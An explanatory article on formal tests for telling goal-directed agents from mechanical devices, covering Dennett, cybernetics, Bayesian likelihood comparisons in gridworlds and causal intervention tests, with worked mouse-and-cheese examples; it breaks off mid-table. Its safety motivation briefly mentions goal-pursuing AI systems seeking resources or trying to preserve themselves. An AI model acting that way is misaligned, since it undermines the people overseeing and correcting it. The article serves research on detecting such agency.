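# Formal tests for telling agents from mechanisms

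## What the tests try to decide

An agent is a system whose behaviour people describe or explain by the outcomes it pursues. A device is a system that people describe by how its outputs depend on its inputs. Most observers would call a foraging mouse an agent and a falling stone a device, although both obey the same laws of physics. Someone with enough information could in principle work out the mouse's path to a piece of cheese from forces and chemistry, without mentioning hunger. Researchers have proposed several formal tests for sorting observed systems into the two classes or placing them somewhere in between.

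We could also say that the stone wants to reach the ground. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that this wish doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the whole path. For a game-playing computer, describing a goal is more useful. The paper's example is AlphaGo's policy network, the part of DeepMind's Go program that proposes a move from the position on the board. It plays at a high level even without searching through possible continuations. A description of its workings would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words and gives an opponent some idea of how it will play.

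AI safety researchers have a practical interest in the question. A system that competently pursues goals can go badly wrong in conditions its designers did not foresee, and it may seek resources or try to preserve itself along the way, as Kenton, Kumar and colleagues note in *Discovering Agents* (2022). Nobody writes goals into a neural network by hand, so developers have to examine a trained network to find out whether it pursues any.

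### Dennett's three stances

Most later writers frame the problem as the philosopher Dennett (1971) did in *Intentional Systems*. He considered how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move, and described three strategies, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, one predicts an object's behaviour from its actual state and the laws of nature. For the computer, this would mean tracing the effects of the input energies through the whole machine until it prints a reply, which Dennett thought possible in principle but pointless. People mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a branch will snap when it snows or that a machine will not answer because it is unplugged.

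Someone taking the design stance predicts what a system will do from what its parts are for, assuming that they work. Someone who has the chess program can work out its reply by following its instructions. A typist can predict that a bell will ring near the margin without knowing any metallurgy.

The intentional stance requires one more assumption. The player supposes that the machine has certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and certain information about the position, then asks what the most rational move would be. Dennett held that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human player. He later wrote in Philosophy Now that one can treat a person, an animal, a thermostat or a chess-playing computer in this way.

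Each added assumption makes prediction easier but adds a way for it to fail. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine malfunctions. An intentional-stance prediction fails if the machine malfunctions or is poorly designed. A program with a blind spot will not find the rational move, and nobody can see the blind spot from the intentional stance.

Dennett thought the strategy would be useful wherever we have reason to assume good design and no other practical way to predict. We routinely use it on animals. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without having read any studies of mice in mazes. He extended the point to creatures on a distant planet that look nothing like us. If natural selection has shaped them, we can work out what they need, assume that they want it and register the facts that bear on getting it, and predict their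 behavior on that basis.

This procedure is circular, as Dennett said. We infer a creature's beliefs from its behaviour by assuming it has certain desires, and we infer its desires from the same behaviour by assuming it has certain beliefs. When a prediction fails, we first revise our view of what the creature knows (he must not have heard) or how much it values its goals, and only later doubt that it is rational at all. This is sensible with people but a serious problem for a test, because an observer who can adjust beliefs and desires without limit can make almost any behaviour look rational, even a stone's. A formal test needs an explicit constraint, such as a fixed list of candidate goals, a penalty for complicated ones, or an experiment whose result could count as evidence against agency.

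Dennett thought it was misplaced to ask whether the chess computer really has beliefs. His definition of an intentional system requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the system helps to explain and predict what it does. The opponent, the redesigner and the repairman can each take a different stance towards the same machine without contradicting each other, so a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. Philosophers dispute whether this is the whole truth or whether having a belief is as objective and internal a matter as having a virus, a comparison Dennett drew in *True Believers*.

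### Purpose in the cybernetics of 1943

Engineers had reached similar ideas a generation earlier. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. They also wrote a short essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of the work on the predictor and was central to the founding of cybernetics, a new field of research on complex systems.

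Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, looked only at what an object does to its surroundings and how this relates to what the surroundings do to it, leaving aside its inner structure. They call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, unlike the flight of a thrown ball. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.

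"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) classes only some machines as intrinsically purposeful. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is one of them. A roulette wheel is not, because it is designed to be purposeless. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but its movement is not directed at any final condition. A gun can hit a target or be fired at random, so attaining a goal is not intrinsic to how it works.

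The torpedo differs in using negative feedback. It uses signals from the target to measure its error and correct its course. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the old word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled in this way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but too fast to be corrected on the way, so it is not teleological in their sense. They also divided systems with feedback into those that only follow and those that predict. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be.

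Their account also allows for a system that has a goal and misses it. A light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback overshoots, overcorrects and swings ever wider. They compared it to a patient with cerebellar disease who tries to carry a glass of water to the mouth and spills it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues concluded that the same behavioural analysis applies to both machines and organisms, and nearly every test since has started from that premise. They also conceded that their definition of purpose was vague and "operationally largely meaningless". The definition's weak point is the phrase "may be interpreted", because they did not specify who does the interpreting, what evidence to use, or how to settle a disagreement.

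### The vocabulary, with a mouse

The formal tests borrow their terms from decision theory, probability and the study of causation. An example from Kenton and colleagues illustrates most of these terms. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1.

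A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps what a system has observed to what it does. "Always go right" and "go right nine times in ten" are both policies. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, here 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and a mouse that chooses left gets it with probability 0.3. If we model the mouse as an agent with this utility function, we expect it to go right, at least most of the time.

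Suppose now that an observer has two hypotheses. On the agent hypothesis the mouse picks the better direction nine times in ten. On the device hypothesis it ignores the cheese and goes either way equally often. The prior is the probability that the observer gives each hypothesis before any evidence, say one half. The mouse then chooses right three times running. The likelihood is the probability of that record if a given hypothesis is true: 0.9³ = 0.729 for the agent hypothesis and 0.5³ = 0.125 for the device hypothesis. The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence, which Bayes' rule gives as

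P(agent | record) = (½ × 0.729) / (½ × 0.729 + ½ × 0.125) ≈ 0.85.

The likelihoods of long records are tiny, so researchers use their logarithms. Natural logarithms of probabilities are measured in nats, and a difference of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Here the agent hypothesis is ahead by ln(0.729/0.125) ≈ 1.76 nats, or odds of nearly six to one. But this lead depends on which mechanism it is compared with. A device that always goes right, whatever happens to the cheese, would have given this record a likelihood of 1, which is higher than the agent hypothesis's 0.729.

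To tell that device from an agent, one has to change something in the mouse's world, and causal models describe such changes. A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others and on noise. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects its utility; the equation for position is "same as the choice, unless the mouse slips". An intervention sets a variable, or changes the rule that governs it, from outside the model. Picking the mouse up and putting it down in the right-hand square is an intervention on its position. Moving the cheese, so that it lies on the left in nine trials out of ten, changes the rule that links position to utility. Given enough trials to notice the change, a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left, while the device will keep going right.

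In the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, a "mechanism variable" represents the rule that governs another variable. In the mouse example, the chance of slipping governs the mouse's position, the usual place of the cheese governs its utility, and the mouse's own policy governs its choice. Every ordinary variable in such a model has a mechanism variable, including the decisions of a perfect agent, so "mechanism" here does not mean something other than an agent. "Device" is a safer word for that contrast.

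### Tests and checklists

Here, a formal test specifies a kind of evidence and a procedure for reaching a verdict from it. The verdict may be a class, a probability or a score. Two people who agree on the set-up should reach the same verdict, and if they reach different ones, they should be able to find the assumption they disagree on.

Much of the recent writing on AI agents offers checklists instead. These are in demand because companies now sell a great deal of software as "agents" without agreeing on what the word means. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, quotes two different definitions. Anthropic defines agents as systems in which large language models direct their own processes and use of tools, while the software company LangChain requires only that a language model decide the control flow of an application. Bent proposes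 three minimum requirements: a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour with planning over several steps, and an awareness of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Systems that meet these requirements are then graded on five dimensions, including autonomy and temporal coherence.

Other lists divide agency differently. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities, from representation and goal-directedness to planning, learning and autonomy, and characterise an agent by its profile across them. They are willing to grant some claim to agency to a sponge larva, which cannot plan but swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. They grant none to a grain of sand in a current, even if it follows a similar path. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five elements, including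 standing intent and feedback with revision, but accepts partial versions of each.

Such lists help people say what kind of software they have built. They do not settle whether a system's behaviour is goal-directed, which is the question the formal tests address, because they include "goal-directed behaviour" as an item to tick. The lists also conflict, and there is no procedure for deciding between them. The sponge larva would fail Bent's planning requirement, although Bent wrote that requirement with AI systems in mind. The conflict is more serious for AlphaGo's policy network, which Bent would exclude because it is purely reactive, but which Orseau and colleagues give as a case that strongly invites the intentional stance.

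### Four kinds of evidence

The formal tests differ most in the evidence they use. Some compare how well an agent hypothesis and a device hypothesis predict a system's recorded behaviour. Others use interventions, in which the tester changes what the system's actions bring about and checks whether its policy changes too. A third group examines whether the system's internal physical states can consistently stand for beliefs, and sometimes for goals. A fourth uses human judgement, with researchers collecting people's opinions about which things have goals and modelling how people form those opinions.

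The choice matters because these kinds of evidence can support different conclusions. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone makes behaviour the definition of agency, although behaviour can easily mislead us about what goes on inside. Kenton and colleagues give a simpler argument against relying on the record of behaviour. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any agent trying to stop it, but the rock would not respond if someone widened the pipe.

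## Recorded behaviour: comparing an agent model with a device model

The mouse that went right three times looked like an agent until we considered a device that always goes right. Any comparison of one agent policy with one device policy has this weakness, because someone can always propose another device that fits better. Orseau and colleagues instead compare the whole class of devices with the whole class of agents. They ask how probable the recorded behaviour is if the system is some device, and how probable it is if the system is some agent.

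### The two mixtures

The test takes for granted that we know what the system is, what it observes and what it does at each time step. A device is then any rule that turns the history so far into a probability for each possible next action. We don't know which rule the system follows, so we give each rule d a prior weight w_d, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the weighted average of the probabilities that the rules give to the record:

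M_d(record) = Σ w_d × d(record).

Statisticians call such an average a mixture. The weights stop a class from scoring higher merely because it is large. For example, if a class has a million equally weighted rules, and one predicts the record perfectly while the rest give it zero probability, the mixture gives the record a probability of one in a million.

An agent's utility function and its model of the environment determine which actions have the highest expected value at each step. A perfectly rational agent would always take one of these actions, but Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes. Their agents take a best action with probability 1 − ε and a worse one with probability ε. The worse actions are all equally likely, and so are the best ones when several tie. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, call this kind of policy ε-greedy.

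The observer doesn't know the error rate ε, so the test averages over all values from 0 to 1. The result is a short formula. Suppose there are A possible actions, exactly one of them is best at each step, and the system takes the best one k times in T steps. An agent with utility function u then gives the record the probability

π_u(record) = (1/(A − 1))^(T − k) × 1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways of choosing k steps out of T. Averaging once more, over a list of candidate goals with weights w_u, gives the agent mixture M_g. Orseau and colleagues give each mixture a prior of one half, so Bayes' rule reduces to

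P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

For their experiments they used very simple devices. Such a device responds only to its own last move and to the kind of cell in front of it. These two facts make up its context, and in each context it has a fixed but unknown probability of making each move. The prior treats every set of such probabilities as equally likely. If a context came up n times, and the system made move i in it n_i times, that context contributes the factor

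(A − 1)! × n_1! × … × n_A! / (n + A − 1)!

and the device mixture is the product of these factors over all contexts.

Orseau and colleagues present devices as the formal counterpart of Dennett's physical stance and leave his design stance aside. The devices in their experiments seem closer to the design stance, because a rule such as "turn when there is a wall ahead" describes how a thing is meant to work and contains no physics.

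The calculation is the same under either name.

### Ten steps in a straight line

Suppose a system takes ten straight steps to a goal. At each step it has four possible moves, one of which is best, and the context never changes.

For the right goal, T and k are both 10, so the formula gives 1/11. The four candidate goals have equal weight and only the right one fits the path, so the agent mixture gives about 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. The device mixture gives 3! × 10!/13! = 1/286. The odds are therefore 286 to 44, or 6.5 to 1, in favour of the agent, and the posterior for "agent" is about 0.87.

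The difference comes from the probability each model gives to each step. After n straight steps, the device mixture gives another straight step a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4), which is 1/4 at first, then 2/5, then 3/6. The agent model with the right goal gives it (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/2 at first, then 2/3, then 3/4. The goal already determines which move to expect, so the record is needed only to estimate how reliable the system is. For the device mixture, the record is also needed to estimate which of the four moves the system favours.

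For a straight path of T steps, the odds in favour of the agent are (T + 2)(T + 3)/24. They slightly favour the device after two steps and the agent after three, and reach about 438 to 1 for the agent after a hundred. Yet a device that never turns would leave the same record. If we limit devices to one favourite move and a single error rate, the device mixture also comes to 1/44 and the posterior falls to one half. Using 26 candidate goals instead of four also lowers the posterior to one half.

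A route with a corner is stronger evidence of an agent. If the system goes five steps along a corridor, meets a wall, and takes five steps up to the goal, the agent mixture still gives the route a probability of 1/44. The device now passes through three contexts, whose factors are 1/56, 1/4 and 1/35, so its mixture gives 1/7,840 and the odds in favour of the agent rise to 178 to 1. They rise because one goal accounts for the whole route, while a device needs a separate reaction for each kind of situation on the way.

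### Six trajectories

Orseau and colleagues tried the test in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells. A triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it. Four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta, are at fixed positions. Each balloon is a candidate goal, with a reward of 1 for an agent that reaches it. The device model uses 24 contexts, one for each combination of six kinds of cell and four possible last moves.

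The experimenter chooses the triangle's moves, so the trajectories illustrate how the formulas behave. They can't show how often the test is right, because there is no independently established answer to compare its results with.

The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each trajectory in nats. A lower figure means a better prediction.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
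| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, 19.47 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, 6.85 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 suffice | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, 11.49 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device, 25.46 |
| Switching goals, with a switching prior | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent, 34.18 |
| Switching goals, without it | 64.49 | 92.14 | device, 27.66 |
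| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, 2.47 |

Guessing at random among the four moves has a log loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, per step. Over the 25 steps in circles, the total is 34.7 nats, which is lower than the agent hypothesis's loss on the same steps.

The odds in favour of agency are nearly 100,000 to 1 for the detour to the blue balloon, but roughly 940 to 1 for the direct walk to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps. The test measures how much better one description predicts the behaviour than the other, not how competent the behaviour is, so a long, imperfect pursuit of a goal can be stronger evidence of agency than a short, perfect one.

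The test clearly classifies wall-following as a device. One of the paper's own examples of a device keeps going in the direction of its last move and makes a quarter turn whenever it faces a wall. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls", but that was not on the list of goals tested, so the test rejected only the idea that the triangle wanted a balloon. The paper prints 17.24 as the negative log of the agent's posterior, but its own likelihoods give 25.46. For the circles, it prints 19.40 instead of 19.47. Neither error affects the verdict, since even 17.24 nats means odds of about 30 million to 1 against an agent.

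### Changing one's mind

In the switching trajectory, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. No single goal explains this well, so an agent model with a fixed goal scores almost 28 nats lower than the device model.

People easily understand that someone's goal can change. If someone walks towards the kitchen, stops, and goes to the front door, we assume they remembered something. Orseau and colleagues took this idea from Baker and colleagues' work on how people infer goals, and added it to their agent model as a switching prior. At step t the agent keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and switches with probability 1/(t + 1).

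Allowing for switches lowers the log probability of the record only slightly when none occur. The probability of keeping one goal for all T steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1), which is a penalty of 4.6 nats over a hundred steps. A switch at step 20 adds a penalty of about 4.4 nats, 3.0 for switching at that step and 1.4 for the choice among four goals. Predicting a move perfectly instead of guessing it raises the log probability by at most 1.39 nats, so a new goal is worth assuming only if it explains at least four moves. Without such a penalty, an observer could explain every move by assuming a new goal.

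The switching prior improved the agent's score by nearly 62 nats. It also lets an observer follow the inference as it develops. From step 3 to step 19, the triangle seems to be heading anywhere except the magenta balloon, and this becomes clearer at step 10, when it enters a corridor. After the triangle turns back, the observer can be certain that its goal is the green balloon only once it has passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

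The 34-nat lead might shrink in a fairer contest, because the devices had no matching freedom to change their rules halfway.

 Orseau and colleagues did not try devices of that kind.

### Why random motion counts as a device

The test classifies the random trajectory as a device with probability 0.92. Orseau and colleagues say that random behaviour is hard to explain either way, and they don't take the result to mean that a device explains it well. Both likelihoods are poor. The paper's table of contexts lists 99 moves, and guessing all of them at random would give a negative log-likelihood of 137.2 nats, which is lower than under either hypothesis.

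The posterior looks decisive because the test allows only two hypotheses, whose probabilities must add up to 1. Both predict badly, but one leads by 2.47 nats, which gives odds of 12 to 1. If we add pure chance as a third hypothesis with an equal prior, its posterior probability is about 99 per cent.

Both classes contain a purely random policy. A device can give all four moves equal probability in every context. An ε-greedy agent moves at random if its error rate is 0.75 when one of the four moves is best, or 0.5 when two tie for best. The best-fitting error rate in the experiment was around 0.6, between these two values. The gap of 2.47 nats therefore comes from how thinly each mixture spreads its prior over non-random policies. Users of the test should check both likelihoods, and the likelihood under random guessing, before interpreting the posterior.

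### Goals made to fit

Orseau and colleagues chose the four candidate goals in the gridworld. Nobody can supply such a list outside a toy world, and without one the test has the same old problem as Dennett's stance, because we could say that the wall-follower wants to visit exactly the cells it visits, in that order.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved a formal version of this worry in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They suppose an observer knows a system's whole policy, including what it would do in response to inputs it never received. The observer may attribute to the system any beliefs about its environment and a goal, defined as a success event, and then asks whether the policy makes success as likely as possible. For every deterministic policy, there is an attribution under which that policy is the only optimal one. The proof uses an environment in which the first departure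 from the policy makes success permanently impossible. A policy that involves chance can never be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well.

McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and name the Bayesian test as an approach it challenges. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) go further and say their work calls into question whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle.

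The theorem does not overturn the results in the table. Orseau and colleagues measure how much probability a weighted list of goals gives to the record, not just whether some goal fits it, and a goal contrived to match one path would carry very little weight on any sensible list. But the theorem does show that optimality alone cannot separate agents from devices, so the test depends entirely on the weights. McGregor and colleagues concede that explaining a real agent by such a contrived belief would rarely be fruitful. They list as a limitation that their framework gives no way to judge which attributions are better, and a weighted likelihood is one way to do so.

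They have a second objection, which choosing different weights can't answer. They see a mechanical description and a description in terms of goals as compatible explanations of the same behaviour, because a policy computed from a goal is also a rule from inputs to outputs. Bayes' rule, however, compares rival hypotheses, so on their view 0.87 can't be the probability of some hidden fact about the system. Orseau and colleagues seem to accept this, since they say that an observer can describe every physical system either way and that the posterior expresses how much sense each description makes to that observer.

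For the general case, Orseau and colleagues consider giving every computer program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. Short programs get more weight, and a goal that just copies out a long path gets almost none. But some programs contain both a planner and a goal. Such a program behaves like an agent but counts as a device, and it is longer than the goal alone only by the length of the planner. The agent hypothesis can therefore never lead the device hypothesis by more than that fixed amount, however long the record is.

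They therefore suggest a speed prior, which also penalises slow programs, such as planners. This creates the opposite problem. The prior does not penalise the planning built into the agent class, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they propose squaring the penalty on goals, from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ).

Suppose, for example, that a device rule is 100 bits long, its running time is ignored, and the rival goals fit the record equally well. A goal that copies the rule at the same length counts as 200 bits and correctly loses. A simple goal of 30 bits counts as 60 and wins. But a genuine goal of 60 bits counts as 120 and also loses, although it is much shorter than the device rule. The argument doesn't establish that two is the right factor, and Orseau and colleagues offer it only as an example. The gridworld experiments used neither prior, so they provide no evidence that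 the remedy works.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) deals with contrived goals by restricting what a goal may be about. Its utility functions can be limited to a chosen set of variables, such as the state of the world, that excludes the system's own actions. This rules out goals such as "to move exactly as it moves", but someone still has to choose the variables.

A goal that gives every outcome the same utility makes every action optimal, but it does not fit every record well. An ε-greedy agent spreads its probability evenly over tied actions, so for the ten straight steps this empty goal gives (1/4)^10 × 1/11, about one in 11.5 million, while the real goal gives 1/11. The empty goal predicts actions no better than guessing, so it would help the agent hypothesis only on records that are close to random.

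### Mistakes that are not random

An ε-greedy agent errs by picking a wrong action at random, but real agents seldom err like that. A weak chess player loses a queen by overlooking a particular kind of threat, and will keep overlooking it, but does not choose one move in five at random. Dennett's intentional stance explains this error through the player's beliefs, because the player wants to win but has not seen the threat.

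Consistent mistakes can greatly worsen the agent model's score. Suppose a system takes a long route to a balloon because its map wrongly shows the short route as blocked. Ten of its 20 steps are wrong according to the true map. The agent mixture's log loss is then 27.5 nats, hardly better than the 27.7 nats from guessing. If the observer used the system's own map, all 20 steps would be optimal and the log loss would be 4.4 nats.

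The general framework of Orseau and colleagues lets the agent's model of its environment be imperfect and improve through learning, but in the gridworld they used only the true map. Adding beliefs is a problem because the theorem of McGregor and colleagues covers the case where the observer may vary beliefs and goals together. An observer who wants to allow for false maps must penalize them, as the switching prior penalizes a change of goal, and no one has shown what the right penalty is.

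*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that behaviour in a given environment can hide what a system is capable of, since the best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck. This objection is less serious because the agent mixture scores choices, not results. A player who makes the right bets with bad cards gets full credit, just as the triangle got credit for approaching a balloon it never reached. The same paper mentions agents that try to keep as wide a range of actions and states open to them as possible, instead of seeking a reward. These are harder for the test to identify because their movements would fit none of the four balloons, so it would probably class them as devices.

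### Later classifiers

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, replace the hand-picked goals with random ones. They generate one set of policies by drawing random reward functions and computing an optimal policy for each, and another by drawing a random action for every state. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probability under the first procedure to its probability under the second. Computing this ratio over all reward functions is infeasible, so they train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from each set. If the classifier estimates a probability p that a policy came from the first set, the ratio is p/(1 − p) by Bayes' rule.

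In random worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state, because policies computed from rewards tend to keep moving towards better states. But the method depended heavily on the world's structure. When Xu and Rivera made the transitions between states fully random and drew 10,000 reward functions, the optimal policies were spread almost evenly, and the most common appeared only one to three times. In such worlds, being optimal for some reward is hardly evidence that a policy comes from an agent, which is consistent with the theorem.

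Xu and Rivera also tried Taxi, a standard test game in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger. The classifiers learned to tell policies trained on rewards in a few states from policies trained on rewards everywhere. But the classifiers' ratings stayed roughly the same when Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the cab got stuck in loops. They call their tests of generalisation in this game inconclusive.

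Another difficulty is that Xu and Rivera use random policies as the comparison class. These are a poor substitute for devices, because most devices are orderly. A wall-follower keeps moving and doesn't behave randomly, so a classifier of this kind might well rate it as goal-directed. Xu and Rivera describe their random policies as a rough approximation to the device mixture, which they find more elegant.

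All these methods start with a system that someone has already singled out. The essay *unsupervised agent discovery* argues that this is not enough to find a powerful agent that works very differently from what we expect, because its parts may be spread out and its boundary unknown. *Learning to See Agents*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, proposes a way to find agents in raw visual data.

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, use a trained agent as the prior for what agents are like. Their system observes an environment and tries to predict its next state on the assumption that an agent is acting in it. It starts from the network weights of an agent trained on a different game, and training penalises large changes to those weights. In effect, the system tests whether something in the scene behaves like a variation on an agent it already has a model of.

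The experiment used a grid of 15 by 15 cells. The prior came from an agent trained to collect food. The agent under observation had learned to reach the lower-left edge, and a decoy moved at random beside it. Over five runs, the observing system learned to imitate the real agent, and after 35 episodes it did far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the agent itself. Kuhn and colleagues infer that the system must have distinguished the agent from the decoy.

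This removes the need for a list of goals, but the method has no device hypothesis, and a random walk is the easiest decoy to reject. An object that follows walls or runs in circles would be a harder test. Kuhn and colleagues also note that they chose a prior agent similar in structure to the observed one, and that they have not tested what happens as the two become less alike.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model's moves in a grid with the optimal route to a goal that the experimenters set. This comparison measures how well a system pursues a known goal, whereas Orseau and colleagues wanted to find out whether a system has a goal.

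## Interventions: would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

A mouse that wants cheese and a clockwork mouse that always goes right produce the same record of movements as long as the cheese stays on the right. Kenton and colleagues raise two objections like this to the Bayesian test of Orseau and colleagues, and propose an experiment instead.

One objection is the rock that happens to fit a pipe, which a test of recorded behaviour alone may classify as an agent.

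The other objection concerns very small problems. Kenton and colleagues interpret the Bayesian test as checking whether a goal gives a shorter description of the behaviour. If a system makes a single choice between two options, every possible behaviour already has a very short description, so no goal can shorten it. The formulas of Orseau and colleagues give a consistent result in a simple case. Suppose a system chooses between left and right T times in a context that never changes, and the only candidate goal favours right. If the system goes right k times, the agent mixture gives the record a probability of 1/((T + 1) × C(T, k)). The device mixture gives it k! × (T − k)!/(T + 1)!, which is the same number, so the odds stay at one to one however long the record gets.

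### Would a more varied record be enough?

A defender of the Bayesian test could reply that these records are too uniform. If they had included pipes of several widths, the rock would have fitted one and let the others leak, and the agent hypothesis would have predicted badly.

The same reply works for the mouse. Suppose the cheese is usually on the right for 20 trials and usually on the left for the next 20, and the mouse switches sides at once. It makes the better choice all 40 times, so the agent mixture gives the record a probability of 1/41. Under a device model with a single context, the record is 20 moves each way, and its probability is smaller by a factor of C(40, 20), or about 138 billion. For the clockwork mouse, which goes right all 40 times, the device model gives 1/41 and the agent mixture gives the smaller probability. Moving the cheese once therefore shifts the odds from even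 to overwhelmingly in favor of the correct model for each mouse.

But anyone who gives this reply accepts most of Kenton and colleagues' view. The evidence now comes from a change in what the system's actions achieve, so somebody has to make that change or wait for it, and waiting is risky. If the cheese moves to the left every winter, and cold weather makes the clockwork mouse veer left, the record will look just like that of a mouse that wants cheese. An experimenter can avoid this problem by moving the cheese on randomly chosen days.

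*Measuring Goal-Directedness* scores how well a goal predicts behaviour. The paper similarly concedes that the score's main drawback is that a result obtained under one set of conditions may not hold under others. Computing the score on data from interventions might fix this, but the paper leaves that for future work.

### A change of policy, not just of action

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They build on Dennett's idea that reasons move agents. For example, a firm sets the price it expects to be most profitable. If it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably change its price.

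The definition is about policies, and a system can change its actions without changing its policy. For example, a clockwork mouse might have a sensor that steers it towards the smell of cheese. When the cheese moves, the mouse changes direction, but its policy is still "go towards the smell". To test whether the policy would change, an experimenter has to change the effects of the mouse's moves, such as by rigging the floor so that it usually slides opposite to the way it chose. A mouse that is after the cheese will learn to set off away from the smell, but the clockwork mouse will keep setting off towards the cheese and sliding away from it. A thermostat wired to a cooler instead of a heater also fails to adapt, and so does a trained network whose weights no longer change, unless we count the process that created them as part of the system.

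The definition also separates what a system is trying to influence from what it merely affects. The mouse leaves footprints on its way to the cheese. If the floor were too hard for footprints, the mouse would still take the same route, so the footprints are a side effect.

### Rules that respond to other rules

Kenton and colleagues describe the mouse's world with three ordinary, or "object-level", variables: the direction the mouse chooses, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. The matching mechanism variables, or rules, are the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor, and the usual place of the cheese.

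An arrow in the causal diagram means that one variable directly affects another. Some arrows connect the ordinary variables, from choice to position and from position to cheese. Others run from each rule to the variable it governs. The test depends on the arrows between rules. If the mouse changes its policy because the cheese is usually in a new place, an arrow runs from the cheese's rule to the policy. This arrow runs against the order of events, since the mouse chooses before it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues note that this fits Garrabrant's earlier description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past through the agent's model of the future.

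Causal modellers usually assume that there are no arrows between rules. In their standard example, altitude varies between countries, but the physical law relating altitude to air temperature is the same in all of them. An agent's policy breaks this assumption because it depends on the rules for the things its actions affect. Kenton and colleagues are in effect looking for such exceptions.

The backward arrow comes from learning. Kenton and colleagues show this with a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The payout odds affect the reward in the first round, which affects the program's policy in the second. If we leave the first round's choice and reward out of the diagram, and treat the rules of both rounds as the same, we get an arrow straight from the payout odds to the policy.

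Repeating the trial also gives the two kinds of variable a practical meaning. Suppose an experimenter keeps returning the mouse to the middle square, and the mouse can learn only from earlier trials. An intervention on a rule applies in every trial, so the mouse can adapt to it. An intervention on an ordinary variable, such as putting the mouse down in the right-hand square, happens in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning. To measure the policy, the experimenter watches many trials after the mouse's behaviour has settled, though measuring it exactly would take infinitely many.

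The mouse must be able to find out about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese and records only the next trial, the mouse will go the old way whether or not it wants cheese. Humans are easier to test in this respect because the experimenter can tell them about the change.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism variable. Someone could draw the cheese's position as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes before it moves, and leave out the rules. The procedure then finds no agent, although the paper considers the two diagrams essentially the same causal model. Repeating the trial partly answers this objection, because whatever stays fixed from trial to trial can count as a rule. This works less well for a person who hears mid-trial that the cheese has moved and immediately changes plan.

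### Moving the cheese

Let p be the probability that the mouse moves the way it chose, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. Going right is then worth pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and it beats going left by

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The sign of this product determines the best policy. The first row of the table is the original set-up, and the other rows are possible interventions.

| p | q | Value of right | Value of left | Best choice |
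|---|---|---|---|---|
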